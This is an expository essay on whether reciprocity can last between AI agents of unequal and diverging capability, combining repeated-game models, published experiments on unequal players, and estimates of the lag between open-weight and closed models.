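# Reciprocity between AI systems of unequal and diverging capability

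## What reciprocity requires, and how unequal AI agents are today

Reciprocity is cooperation in which each side helps because the other does. Farmers who help with each other's harvests practise it, and so do shops that send each other customers. Biologists and economists explain such exchanges with models of repeated interactions, most of which assume two partners about equally able to help and hurt each other.

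That assumption fits AI agents poorly. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, on its own or on a user's behalf. Most agents today run on large language models, some on the strongest in existence and others on models that are small, cheap or a year old. A capability asymmetry is a lasting difference between two agents in what they can produce, work out, or do to each other. Whether reciprocity can last despite such an asymmetry, particularly a growing one, depends on what sustains the cooperation: expected future gains, the threat of punishment, the freedom to change partners, the alternatives each side has, alliances, or an outside party that enforces agreements.

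### Reciprocity and its look-alikes

Suppose two agents maintain software libraries that depend on each other. Each fixes the bugs the other reports, and each would stop if the other did. This is direct reciprocity, which requires the same partners to interact repeatedly. When agents rarely meet twice, reputation can replace shared history. In this indirect reciprocity, an agent helps those with a record of helping others, and third parties help it in return.

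Obedience, coercion and charity can also lead one agent to help another. Under obedience, a small model summarises a hundred documents because the larger model in charge of the job tells it to, and would do so even if the larger model had never helped it. Under coercion, an agent gives up computing time because another agent, which controls a shared server, threatens to delete its files and offers nothing in exchange. In charity, an agent answers a newcomer's question on a forum with no prospect of a favour back from the newcomer or anyone else.

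Reciprocity differs from obedience, coercion and charity in what would make the help stop. Reciprocal help ends when the partner stops helping, obedient help when the instruction ends, and coerced help when the threat loses its force. Charity does not depend on what the recipient does. A month of records of two agents helping each other is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity unless it also shows what each does after the other refuses. This matters especially for language models, because developers train them to help almost anyone, and two of them may help each other steadily without either making its help conditional on the other's.

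When partners are unequal, obedience and coercion are easy to mistake for reciprocity. A stronger agent that no longer gives anything back may keep receiving work from a weaker one through commands or threats, and the work will look the same as before.

### Why equals can sustain it

The simplest model of the exchange is the repeated donation game. In each round, two players each decide whether to help the other. A player who helps loses *c* and the partner gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Each player gets *b* − *c* if both help and 0 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets −*c* and the partner gets *b*.

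In a single round neither player has a reason to help, since a refusal saves *c* whatever the other does. Repetition can supply the reason. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that the two meet again after any given round, and let both follow a blunt rule: help until the partner refuses once, then never help again. A player who keeps helping can expect a total of

(*b* − *c*) + δ(*b* − *c*) + δ²(*b* − *c*) + … = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ).

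A player who refuses at the outset takes *b* immediately and gets nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good as refusing when (*b* − *c*) / (1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to

δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If two players are equals, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one third. When the chance of another meeting is 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 2/0.1 = 20, compared with 3 for refusing. When the chance is 0.2, cooperation is worth 2.5 and refusing is still worth 3, so each player does better by taking the help and giving none. Tit-for-tat, a milder rule in which a player copies the partner's previous move, has the same threshold.

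Above the threshold, mutual help is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual refusal is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. The inequality therefore shows when cooperation can last once it exists, but not whether two strangers will ever start cooperating.

### Five kinds of inequality

In the game above, both players have the same *b* and *c*, have the same information, and act at the same pace. Neither can hurt the other except by withholding help, and neither has an alternative to dealing with the other. Real pairs of agents can differ on each of these points, and "more capable" can mean at least five different things.

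Agents can differ in how much their help is worth. A stronger agent's code review may save its partner ten hours, while the partner's review saves the stronger agent only one. The two agents then have different stakes in the relationship.

**The power to harm.** The donation game leaves out an agent's ability to damage its partner's files, accounts or reputation. This ability need not closely track general capability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a test in which the model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in an offline test environment and without human input. GLM 5.3 is well behind the leading models in cybersecurity. It is also open-weight, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware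 can run it. A browser is an easier target than an alert and better-equipped agent, but the result suggests that a weaker agent is not necessarily harmless.

**Strategic skill.** One agent may be better at predicting the other, spotting which lapses go unnoticed, or planning many moves ahead. Even recent models differ in long-range planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that on the hardest setting of the card game Slay the Spire, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, while the other models tested won almost none. The game is single-player, so it tests planning but does little to test how well a model predicts a partner.

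A difference in speed can make cooperation harder to sustain. If a fast agent can take without giving for *k* rounds before its slow partner notices and stops helping, it collects *b* in each of those rounds. The condition for cooperation then tightens from δ ≥ *c*/*b* to δ*ᵏ* ≥ *c*/*b*, where δ is the chance of meeting again. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and a delay of three rounds, δ must be at least 0.69, roughly double the original 0.33, even though the value of each agent's help is unchanged.

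**How easily one can be replaced.** In the basic game, a player who loses its partner gets 0 from then on. An agent that can hire a substitute gets more than 0, so it has less to lose from a break. Substitutes at any fixed level of skill are quickly getting cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, work that an agent could sell for $1.30 this year will be available elsewhere for $0.10 next year.

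Two agents can each have advantages over the other. A small model may be faster than a large one but easier to replace, and an agent with little general skill may have the only password to a database that its partner needs.

### Where agents already meet

In marketplaces, agents bargain over goods and services for the people they represent. In shared codebases, they propose changes, review each other's work and fix what other agents broke. Agent teams divide a job among several models, often with a large model in charge and smaller ones doing the routine parts. Agents also post and reply to each other in public on social networks for agents, such as Moltbook, which opened in January 2026.

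These settings leave very different amounts of room for reciprocity. Two agents that haggle over a second-hand bicycle may never meet again, which puts δ near zero unless buyers and sellers carry reputations from one deal to the next. A codebase is more promising, since the same agents may work on it for months and the record of who fixed what is permanent. Agents on a team with a single owner help each other mostly out of obedience to that owner. On a social network, names recur and help is visible, but replying takes an agent so little effort that it is hard to tell an exchange of favours from a habit of answering. In all of these settings, an agent also needs some memory of its partner, in saved notes or a log it can consult, to make its help depend on what the partner did last time.

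Such meetings could become very common. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist. This is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models. If it is roughly right, most agents will be much weaker than the best ones.

### Whether capabilities are diverging

AI systems can be unequal in capability without growing further apart. The most thorough public evidence on whether they are diverging comes from comparisons between open-weight models and closed ones, which outsiders can use only through services run by the developer or its partners.

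In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A second Epoch AI analysis, for January to May 2026, put the lag at four months and the gap at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

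The four-month figure depends on a generous rule. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test data. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the lag grew to six months. That longer figure is more consistent with the 8-point gap in scores. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) arrived in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

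In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM 5.3 scored 160 on a version of the index that covers only cyber skills. Mantell and Stewart note that this is between the scores of two OpenAI models from the spring, GPT-5.4 (157, in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, in April), and that the leading closed models had since reached 171.

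The lags of three months, four months and then six to seven do not form a trend, because the last figure concerns a different skill and some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the cyber gap narrow. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3, was four to seven months behind, whereas its internal tests of earlier open-weight models had shown a lag of six to ten months. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cyber. These findings are compatible, since a gap can shrink and still be large. The lag also varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

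*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general measurement, dated 3 December 2026, using a different index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before the measurement. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and another 29 days had passed since. Because these lags grow daily and drop when somebody releases a better open-weight model, a single reading can mislead in either direction. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare. Raschka gives 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when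 it came out on 1 December.

On this evidence, weaker models trail the leaders by roughly two to seven months, with no clear sign that the gap is growing. Scores may somewhat overstate the weaker models' abilities. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

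### What a constant lag means for ability

Converting a lag in months into a gap in ability requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. If the leader gains 14 index points a year and the follower takes the same path six months later, the follower stays 7 points behind as both improve.

The gap looks different in other units. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Task length grows by repeated doubling, so Epoch AI uses its logarithm, which rises roughly in a straight line. On this measure, a constant lag in time means a constant ratio between task lengths. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated from METR's data that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. That lag is 0.8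 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 0.8). If a closed model can manage twelve-hour tasks, an open-weight model at the same date can manage tasks of just under seven hours. After one more doubling, the figures are twenty-four and just under fourteen. The difference has grown from about five hours to ten, but the open-weight model can still handle tasks 57% as long.

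Which of these matters depends on whether the work can be divided. If it can, the weaker agent may keep contributing the same share as before. At first, neither agent can do a twenty-hour job that can't be divided, but later the stronger one can do it alone.

This assumes that the leaders advance at a steady pace, but they may have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Faster progress can widen the gap in ability even if the lag in months stays the same. If the index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, a follower six months behind would trail by 14 points instead of 7.

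The significance of this is disputed. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a recent post to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist reads the public scores differently. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, which may reflect the same change in training methods, made later. On that reading, Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI, but there is no evidence yet that the frontier as a whole has sped up a second time. Claude Fable 5.2 did score 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, five points above the previous record and above the existing trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is one data point. Mozilla estimated that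 open-weight models had a doubling time of 3.9 months, shorter than that of closed models, and found a gap of only five index points between the two on 1 September.

### Small models and unreleased ones

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models leave out a difference that many agents meet every day, the one between large and small models from the same developer. Scores from Epoch AI show its size:

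| Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | 141.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 150.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 143.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 156.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano (March 2026) | 146.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 161.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026) | 156.2 | 4.9 |

Three of these four gaps are about as large as the average gap between open-weight and closed models. The widest, between two models that OpenAI released twelve days apart, equals almost nine months of progress at the frontier. The most recent gap is the narrowest, so these pairs do not show divergence either. They do show that two agents from one company can differ more in capability than agents from rival companies, and the choice between them often depends on what a user will pay. Agents that run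 on a user's own computer may lag even further. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year.

The other omission, unreleased models, is harder to measure. Leading developers do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI gives this as a reason its estimate may be too low. Sometimes access is restricted only briefly. Google DeepMind gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to the public on 13 October. In other cases outsiders learn of a model only from its results. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had been open since 2008. An agent dealing with such a system has no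 public score to consult and may not learn how unequal they are until the dealings are over.

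## How unequal stakes change the incentive to cooperate

A strong agent that gives more valuable help than it receives has less to lose than its partner if cooperation ends. It can withhold much of its help and the partner will still want to continue. A donation game in which the two players have different costs and benefits can show how much the strong agent can withhold, and how wide the gap between them can get before the exchange stops.

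### A donation game between unequal players

Call the players S, for strong, and W, for weak. In each round, W gives full help, which costs W *c*_W and is worth *b*_S to S. Full help from S would cost S *c*_S and be worth *b*_W to W, but S gives only a fraction *q* of it, which costs S *q*·*c*_S and is worth *q*·*b*_W to W. As in the game between equals, each player permanently stops helping once the other gives less than agreed.

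If S keeps to the arrangement, it can expect a total of (*b*_S − *q*·*c*_S) / (1 − δ). If it refuses, it takes *b*_S now and gets nothing later. Keeping to the arrangement is at least as good when

*q*·*c*_S ≤ δ·*b*_S.

The same calculation for W gives

*c*_W ≤ δ·*q*·*b*_W.

S's condition sets a ceiling on *q*, because S will not give too much. W's condition sets a floor, because W will not work for too little. Some value of *q* satisfies both only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling, which requires

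δ² ≥ (*c*_S·*c*_W) / (*b*_S·*b*_W).

(S cannot give more than its full help, so *c*_W ≤ δ·*b*_W must also hold.) When the players are equal, the condition reduces to δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

This is an elementary illustration, not a published result. Suppose full help costs each player 1, S's full help is worth 5 to W, W's help is worth only 0.5 to S, and δ is 0.9. The ceiling is then 0.45 and the floor about 0.22. S will never give full help, because that would cost it 1 per round and return only 0.5, but the exchange can last if S gives a quarter or two fifths of its full help. In the table, only the value of W's help to S changes.

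| Value of W's help to S (*b*_S) | Values of *q* that can last | W's gain per round at the highest *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 to 1 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.22 to 0.90 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 to 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | none | 0 |

As W's help loses value, W's terms get worse long before the exchange ends. It ends only when *b*_S drops below about 0.25, a twentieth of what S's full help is worth to W. By then W is giving up 1 to provide S with 0.25, which makes sense only in return for S's help.

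The exchange lasts this long because the joint condition depends on the product of the two benefits. W gains so much from S's help that it accepts a small share of that help. If greater capability also makes S's help more valuable, this partly offsets the falling value of W's help. With *b*_W at 10 instead of 5, the exchange survives until *b*_S falls to about 0.12.

Much of the possible gain is still lost. At *q* = 0.45, the two players together gain 1.3 per round, whereas full help from both would produce 3.5. S withholds the rest of its help because W has nothing more to offer in return.

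Some help can't be divided; half a bug fix, for example, is useless. S can then help fully in some rounds and not at all in others. In the example with *b*_S = 0.5, cooperation can last if S helps every third round. Helping every second round is too much for S, and helping every fourth is too little for W, which would do better to take S's help once and then stop.

All of this depends on how likely the players are to meet again. If δ is 0.5, the exchange fails when *b*_S drops below 0.8. If another meeting is certain, the exchange lasts until *b*_S falls to 0.2, at which point no value of *q* lets both players gain. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes the same limit for equal players. Once a player gives up as much by helping as the other gains, no strategy can make cooperation a best reply, however much history it uses.

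The example also assumes that each player knows what the other gives up by helping and what that help is worth, and that neither has a better offer elsewhere. It doesn't determine where between the floor and the ceiling the two will settle, which depends on bargaining.

### Resources and the skill to use them

An agent's contribution depends on both its resources and how well it uses them. A strong model may have a smaller computing budget than a weak one. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) uses a repeated public goods game to treat differences in resources and in productivity as separate kinds of inequality.

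In every round, each player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies each player's contribution by that player's productivity, then splits the pool equally, regardless of who contributed. If two players have productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, a token from the more productive player grows to 1.9 and returns 0.95 to each, so the contributor loses 0.05 and the partner gains 0.95. When the less productive player contributes a token, that player loses 0.35 and the partner gains 0.65. Every contribution raises the players' combined payoff but lowers the contributor's own payoff for that round.

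Full cooperation means that both players always contribute everything. Hauser and colleagues prove that it can last if and only if the threat to stop contributing forever is strong enough to hold every player. With two players, each player *i* and partner *j* must satisfy

δ·*r*_j·*e*_j ≥ (2 − *r*_i)·*e*_i,

where *e* is a player's endowment and *r* its productivity. The left side reflects what the partner's future contributions are worth to player *i*, and the right side what player *i* saves by keeping its tokens now.

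A player with a large endowment has less incentive to cooperate, because it saves more by keeping its tokens and its partner has less to withhold in response. If one player has nearly all the tokens, full cooperation is impossible however productive the players are. The less productive player loses more on each token it contributes, so it has the strongest temptation to keep its tokens. Giving that player a smaller share of the tokens reduces this temptation and gives the more productive player more to withhold.

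Dividing the endowment plays the same role here as choosing *q* in the donation game. Under the best division, the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation satisfies δ² = (2 − *r*₁)(2 − *r*₂) / (*r*₁·*r*₂). This is the joint condition again, because each token contributed lowers the giver's payoff by (2 − *r*)/2 and raises the partner's by *r*/2.

Hauser and colleagues tested the theory on 436 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. They paired the participants at random and told each one both players' endowments and productivities, which stayed fixed. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, with a 50% chance of another after each round from the twentieth on. Participants earned $1.00 for taking part and an average bonus of $1.70. Of 218 pairs, 203 finished. The table gives the five set-ups, the lowest δ at which full cooperation is possible in each, and the results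 for the first 20 rounds.

| Set-up | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ | Share of tokens contributed | Gain over endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| More productive player holds more | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
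| Less productive player holds more | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Pairs gained most when the more productive player had more tokens, and least when the less productive player did. Hauser and colleagues call these arrangements aligned and misaligned inequality (unrelated to AI alignment). Aligned pairs contributed about the same share of their tokens as pairs with equal endowments and unequal productivities, but they earned more because more of the tokens came from the more productive player.

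Misaligned pairs do poorly because each player gets only 72.5 tokens when both contribute everything. The player who started with 75 would do better without cooperation, so the threat of ending it gives that player no reason to contribute. In an aligned pair, full cooperation gives each player 87.5 tokens, well above even the larger endowment.

Unequal endowments did nearly as much damage when both players were equally productive, although full cooperation is possible in theory if δ is at least 0.75. That threshold assumes that players threaten never to cooperate again, so a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. When Hauser and colleagues simulated players who make occasional mistakes, high levels of cooperation emerged only where a more forgiving rule, win-stay lose-shift, was stable. Under this rule, players contribute nothing for one round after their relative contributions differ,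 then start again. This penalty is too small to deter the richer player, which gains 15 tokens by keeping its endowment for one round and then loses only 5 in the round without cooperation, when it earns 75 instead of 80.

Misaligned pairs kept cooperating, but their contributions were low from the start and unequal. Contributions showed no significant downward trend over the 20 rounds, although Hauser and colleagues write that cooperation "quickly breaks down" in this set-up. The poorer, more productive player contributed 62.9% of its tokens and the richer one 39.7%. The poorer player matched or exceeded the share its partner had just given in 85.9% of rounds, and the richer player in 44.9%.

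In 12.4% of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was one player's whole endowment and a third of the other's. This left them with 40 and 90 tokens, each 15 more than without cooperation. As in the donation game, a partial contribution can keep an exchange going when full help from both sides cannot.

The experiment tested only one pair of unequal productivities, and its participants played for small stakes. An earlier three-person experiment found no difference between aligned and misaligned groups. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment was too short for reciprocity to develop, since its groups played only six rounds and knew the number in advance.

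For AI agents, endowments could be computing time, access to data or permission to use certain tools. A strong model with a large budget and a weak one with a small budget resemble an aligned pair. If a user gives the strong model a tight budget and lets the weak one run without limit, the pair is misaligned, and the theory predicts that the weak model will hold back. The comparison holds only if both agents benefit from the joint work whether or not they contributed, as they might from a shared codebase.

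### Durable cooperation and productive cooperation

Giving the more productive player a larger share makes cooperation more durable and raises the total payoff, but the most durable division is not the one with the highest payoff. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, call the division that can sustain full cooperation at the lowest δ the most resilient. The most efficient division is the one with the highest total payoff among those that can sustain full cooperation at a given δ.

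For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the most resilient division under their formulas gives the more productive player 69% of the endowment. Full cooperation can then last at any δ above 0.17, and it turns 100 tokens into 171. If δ is 0.9, the most efficient division gives that player 92% and produces 185 tokens. But if δ fell even slightly below 0.9, that player would do better to keep their whole share.

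Hübner and colleagues prove that the most efficient division is more unequal than the most resilient one, unless the players are equally productive or only one division works at all. They also simulated players who gradually adopt better strategies but sometimes make mistakes. With the same two productivities, and the error rate most favourable to cooperation, total payoffs were highest when the more productive player had 79%, which is between that player's shares in the theoretically most efficient and most resilient divisions. In noisier conditions, divisions close to the most resilient one tended to do better.

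In larger groups, the most efficient division of endowments can exclude the weakest member from the exchange. Hübner and colleagues simulated three players with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, and the group earned most when the players received 65%, 35% and 0% of the total endowment. The third player still collects a third of the pool, but only because the rules of the game require it. It has nothing to withhold, so its share is closer to charity than to reciprocity. The most resilient division, by contrast, always leaves every player with something to contribute.

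If productivities stay the same as the group grows, the most resilient division approaches equal shares. Cooperation between two or three agents of unequal skill may therefore be most resilient when their budgets are quite unequal, while a large team may need nearly equal budgets.

These results assume that players contribute the same amount in every round. Hübner (2025), in *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, finds that unequal players can sometimes raise the total by varying their contributions over time.

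### Equal payoffs and fair payoffs

When players are equals, full mutual help gives both the same payoff, so an equal outcome is also proportionate. Between unequal players, the equal and proportionate outcomes differ. In *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, Dimou and McAvoy (2025) distinguish them using a donation game where one player gives up 1 to give the other 3, and the other gives up 1 to give 2. Each player receives what the other gives, so full mutual help leaves the more productive player with 1 per round and the less productive one with 2. Dimou and McAvoy call an outcome fair if it keeps this one-to-two ratio, and equal if both players get the same payoff.

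They then ask which of these outcomes a player can impose alone, whatever the partner does. In this example, their formula implies that the more productive player can impose equality whenever δ is at least 0.75. If δ is 0.9, it can do this by refusing in the first round, then helping with probability 0.83 if the partner has just helped and never if the partner has just refused. Expected payoffs are then equal against any partner.

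The less productive player cannot do this because it cannot cancel out its partner's effect on the difference between their payoffs. Its help shifts that difference by 3 (the 1 it gives up plus the 2 its partner gains), while its partner's help shifts it by 4. Neither player can impose the fair ratio alone unless the game effectively never ends.

Enforcing equality in this way leaves the weaker side worse off than full mutual help would. A partner that always helps gets 1.25 per round instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2.5. Similarly, in the earlier example with *b*_S = 0.5, S and W gain 0.25 each when S gives only a quarter of its full help, which is close to the worst terms W would accept. Because the weaker player often gains more from cooperation, a rule of equal gains can favour the stronger one.

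### Experiments with unequal AI agents

Language-model agents show some sign of applying an equality rule, and of dropping it when it requires them to give up too much. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents built on Google's Gemini Pro played a repeated Cournot game, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and its profit per unit is its own valuation minus the total output of all firms. Each agent ran in a separate session and did not know the other's valuation.

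When two agents both had a valuation of 15, selfish play would have led each to produce 5 units and earn 25. Instead, one agent cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75 and earned about 28. Their restraint also depended on the opponent's, as reciprocity requires. When Yao and colleagues made one agent's opponent raise output to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5, and it returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut back.

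Yao and colleagues then widened the gap between the two valuations. With a small gap, the agents still produced similar amounts, although one of them could have earned more in the short run by deviating. With a large gap, each agent played its best response to the other. The change was sudden, but Yao and colleagues do not say how large the gap was when it happened. They model the change, based on the agents' written reasoning, as a tolerance threshold in which an agent tries to match its opponent's output until the profit it gives up exceeds some limit.

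The structure of the game makes such a break understandable. Suppose the valuations are 15 and 12. Under selfish play, the stronger agent produces 6 units and earns 36, and the weaker one produces 3 and earns 9. With this gap in valuations, the stronger agent can earn no more than about 28 if both must produce the same amount, so it has good reason to abandon equal output. But both would gain if they cut output by different amounts. By producing 5 and 2.5 units, they would earn 37.5 and 11.25.

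The agents may also have missed such terms because they lacked information. Yao and colleagues found that an agent usually assumed its opponent's valuation was the same as its own, which becomes less accurate as the gap between the valuations widens. The results come mainly from one model and depend on the prompt. In a second game about sharing a resource, the prompt included an explanation of the benefits of joint restraint and instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation, so the agents cooperated partly because they were following instructions.

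Developers can also train agents to prefer equality. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects unequal agents that learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. Some agents' rewards included an inequity-aversion term, which lowers the reward when an agent earns less or more than the others. Other agents' rewards included a social-value term, which lowers the reward when the balance between an agent's earnings and everyone else's departs from a target, here equality.

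One test was Harvest, a game in which ten agents collect apples. The apples grow back only if the agents leave some nearby, and an agent can zap another out of the game for 25 steps. Demir and colleagues made each apple worth 1.5 to five of the agents and 0.5 to the other five. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell behind, incurred heavy penalties for doing so, and stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

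The social-value term was meant to encourage cooperation, but under it high-reward agents spent more time out of the game than low-reward agents, even though both types zapped equally often. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward ones, since the term gave them a reason to narrow the gap by removing high earners.

Their remedy compares each agent's earnings with its own range of possible earnings instead of with the earnings of others. They illustrate it with two prisoners, one of whom has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every possible sentence. If both cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. On the rescaled measure, they have done equally well, because each sentence lies two thirds of the way from that prisoner's worst possible result to the best.

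With this correction, the low-reward agents in Harvest no longer had a reason to single out the high earners, and the difference in time spent out of the game disappeared. In Coins, a two-agent game in which taking the other agent's coins hurts that agent, both agents learned to collect only their own. The corrected method also let agents rely on local information and, in some tests, gave different agents different weights, so rescaling may not account for all of the improvement.

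These agents cooperated because their designers had changed their rewards, so their cooperation was not reciprocity. Rescaling also makes large inequalities acceptable by definition, because an agent that earns a third as much per apple as its neighbour counts as equally well off once both reach the same point in their own ranges.

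## Whether a more sophisticated player can exploit a simpler one

Two agents with equal stakes in a relationship can still differ in strategic skill. Greater skill wins at chess, but it is a less reliable advantage in games where both sides can gain. In those games, a simple player that can't change its behaviour sometimes takes most of the gains.

In this example, the stakes are equal: both players play the donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, with 1 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers. Two players who help each other earn 3 each per round, and two who refuse earn 1 each. If only one helps, the helper earns 0 and the other player earns 4. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interests.

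### An unlimited player against a finite machine

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between a player with unlimited reasoning power and one that must use a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine's current state determines its next move, and the partner's move determines which state follows. Tit-for-tat needs only two states, one for helping and one for refusing.

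The game never ends, and each player cares only about its long-run average payoff. The automaton must also be connected, meaning its partner can steer it from any state to any other. This condition excludes the rule of never helping again after one refusal, because a partner that refuses once can never get the automaton to help again.

Under these conditions the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does best against any automaton. It experiments until it knows how the machine responds, then steers the machine into the cycle of states that gives it the highest average payoff. The experiments don't lower its long-run average, and in a connected machine the player can still reach the best cycle after any experiment.

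But the weaker player can predict this when choosing an automaton, and can pick one whose most profitable cycle for the partner is even more profitable for the weaker player. Gilboa and Samet, whose paper is subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", call this blackmail.

A machine with three states is enough to show how this exploitation works (the example is an illustration and doesn't come from the cited work). The machine helps in its open state and refuses in its toll state. If the partner helps in every round, the machine alternates between the two. If the partner refuses while the machine is open, the machine enters a penalty state, where it refuses until the partner helps, and then moves to the toll state. It returns to the open state only when the partner helps again.

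A partner that always helps this machine earns 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 1.5. If it refuses whenever the machine helps, it earns 4 but then has to help for two rounds that earn it 0, an average of 1.33. If it never helps, it earns 1. The unlimited player therefore does best by always helping, and the machine averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from full mutual help.

The unlimited player does badly here because it adapts and the machine doesn't. Threatening to refuse until it gets better terms wouldn't work, because the machine can't respond to threats. Whoever chose the machine knew that the unlimited player would find and play the best response to it.

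### Why the advantage disappears in zero-sum games

The automaton can influence the unlimited player only if it has something to offer. In a zero-sum game it has nothing to offer, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet prove that in such games the unlimited player can push any finite automaton's long-run payoff down to its security level, the most the automaton can guarantee itself against any opponent.

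In the game Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Once the unlimited player can predict the machine's moves, it wins every round, whichever side the machine shows. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, point out that the machine therefore can't reward or punish its opponent. The machine can do so in the prisoner's dilemma, where its opponent can earn at most 4 in a round if the machine helps and at most 1 if it refuses.

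This difference also affects how long the unlimited player takes to learn. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It refuses until the partner plays a particular sequence of moves, and then helps for as long as the partner refuses. If the automaton has *n* states, the sequence has *n* − 1 moves, and finding it can take about 2^(*n* − 1) rounds. For 21 states, that is more than a million rounds. In Matching Pennies there is no reward to lock away, and the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the automaton's size.

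Even in zero-sum games, predicting an opponent can require a very large advantage in size. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) analyze games between two automata of different sizes. The larger one can play as if it knew the other's moves in advance only if it is exponentially larger. With two possible moves, predicting a 20-state automaton takes roughly a million states.

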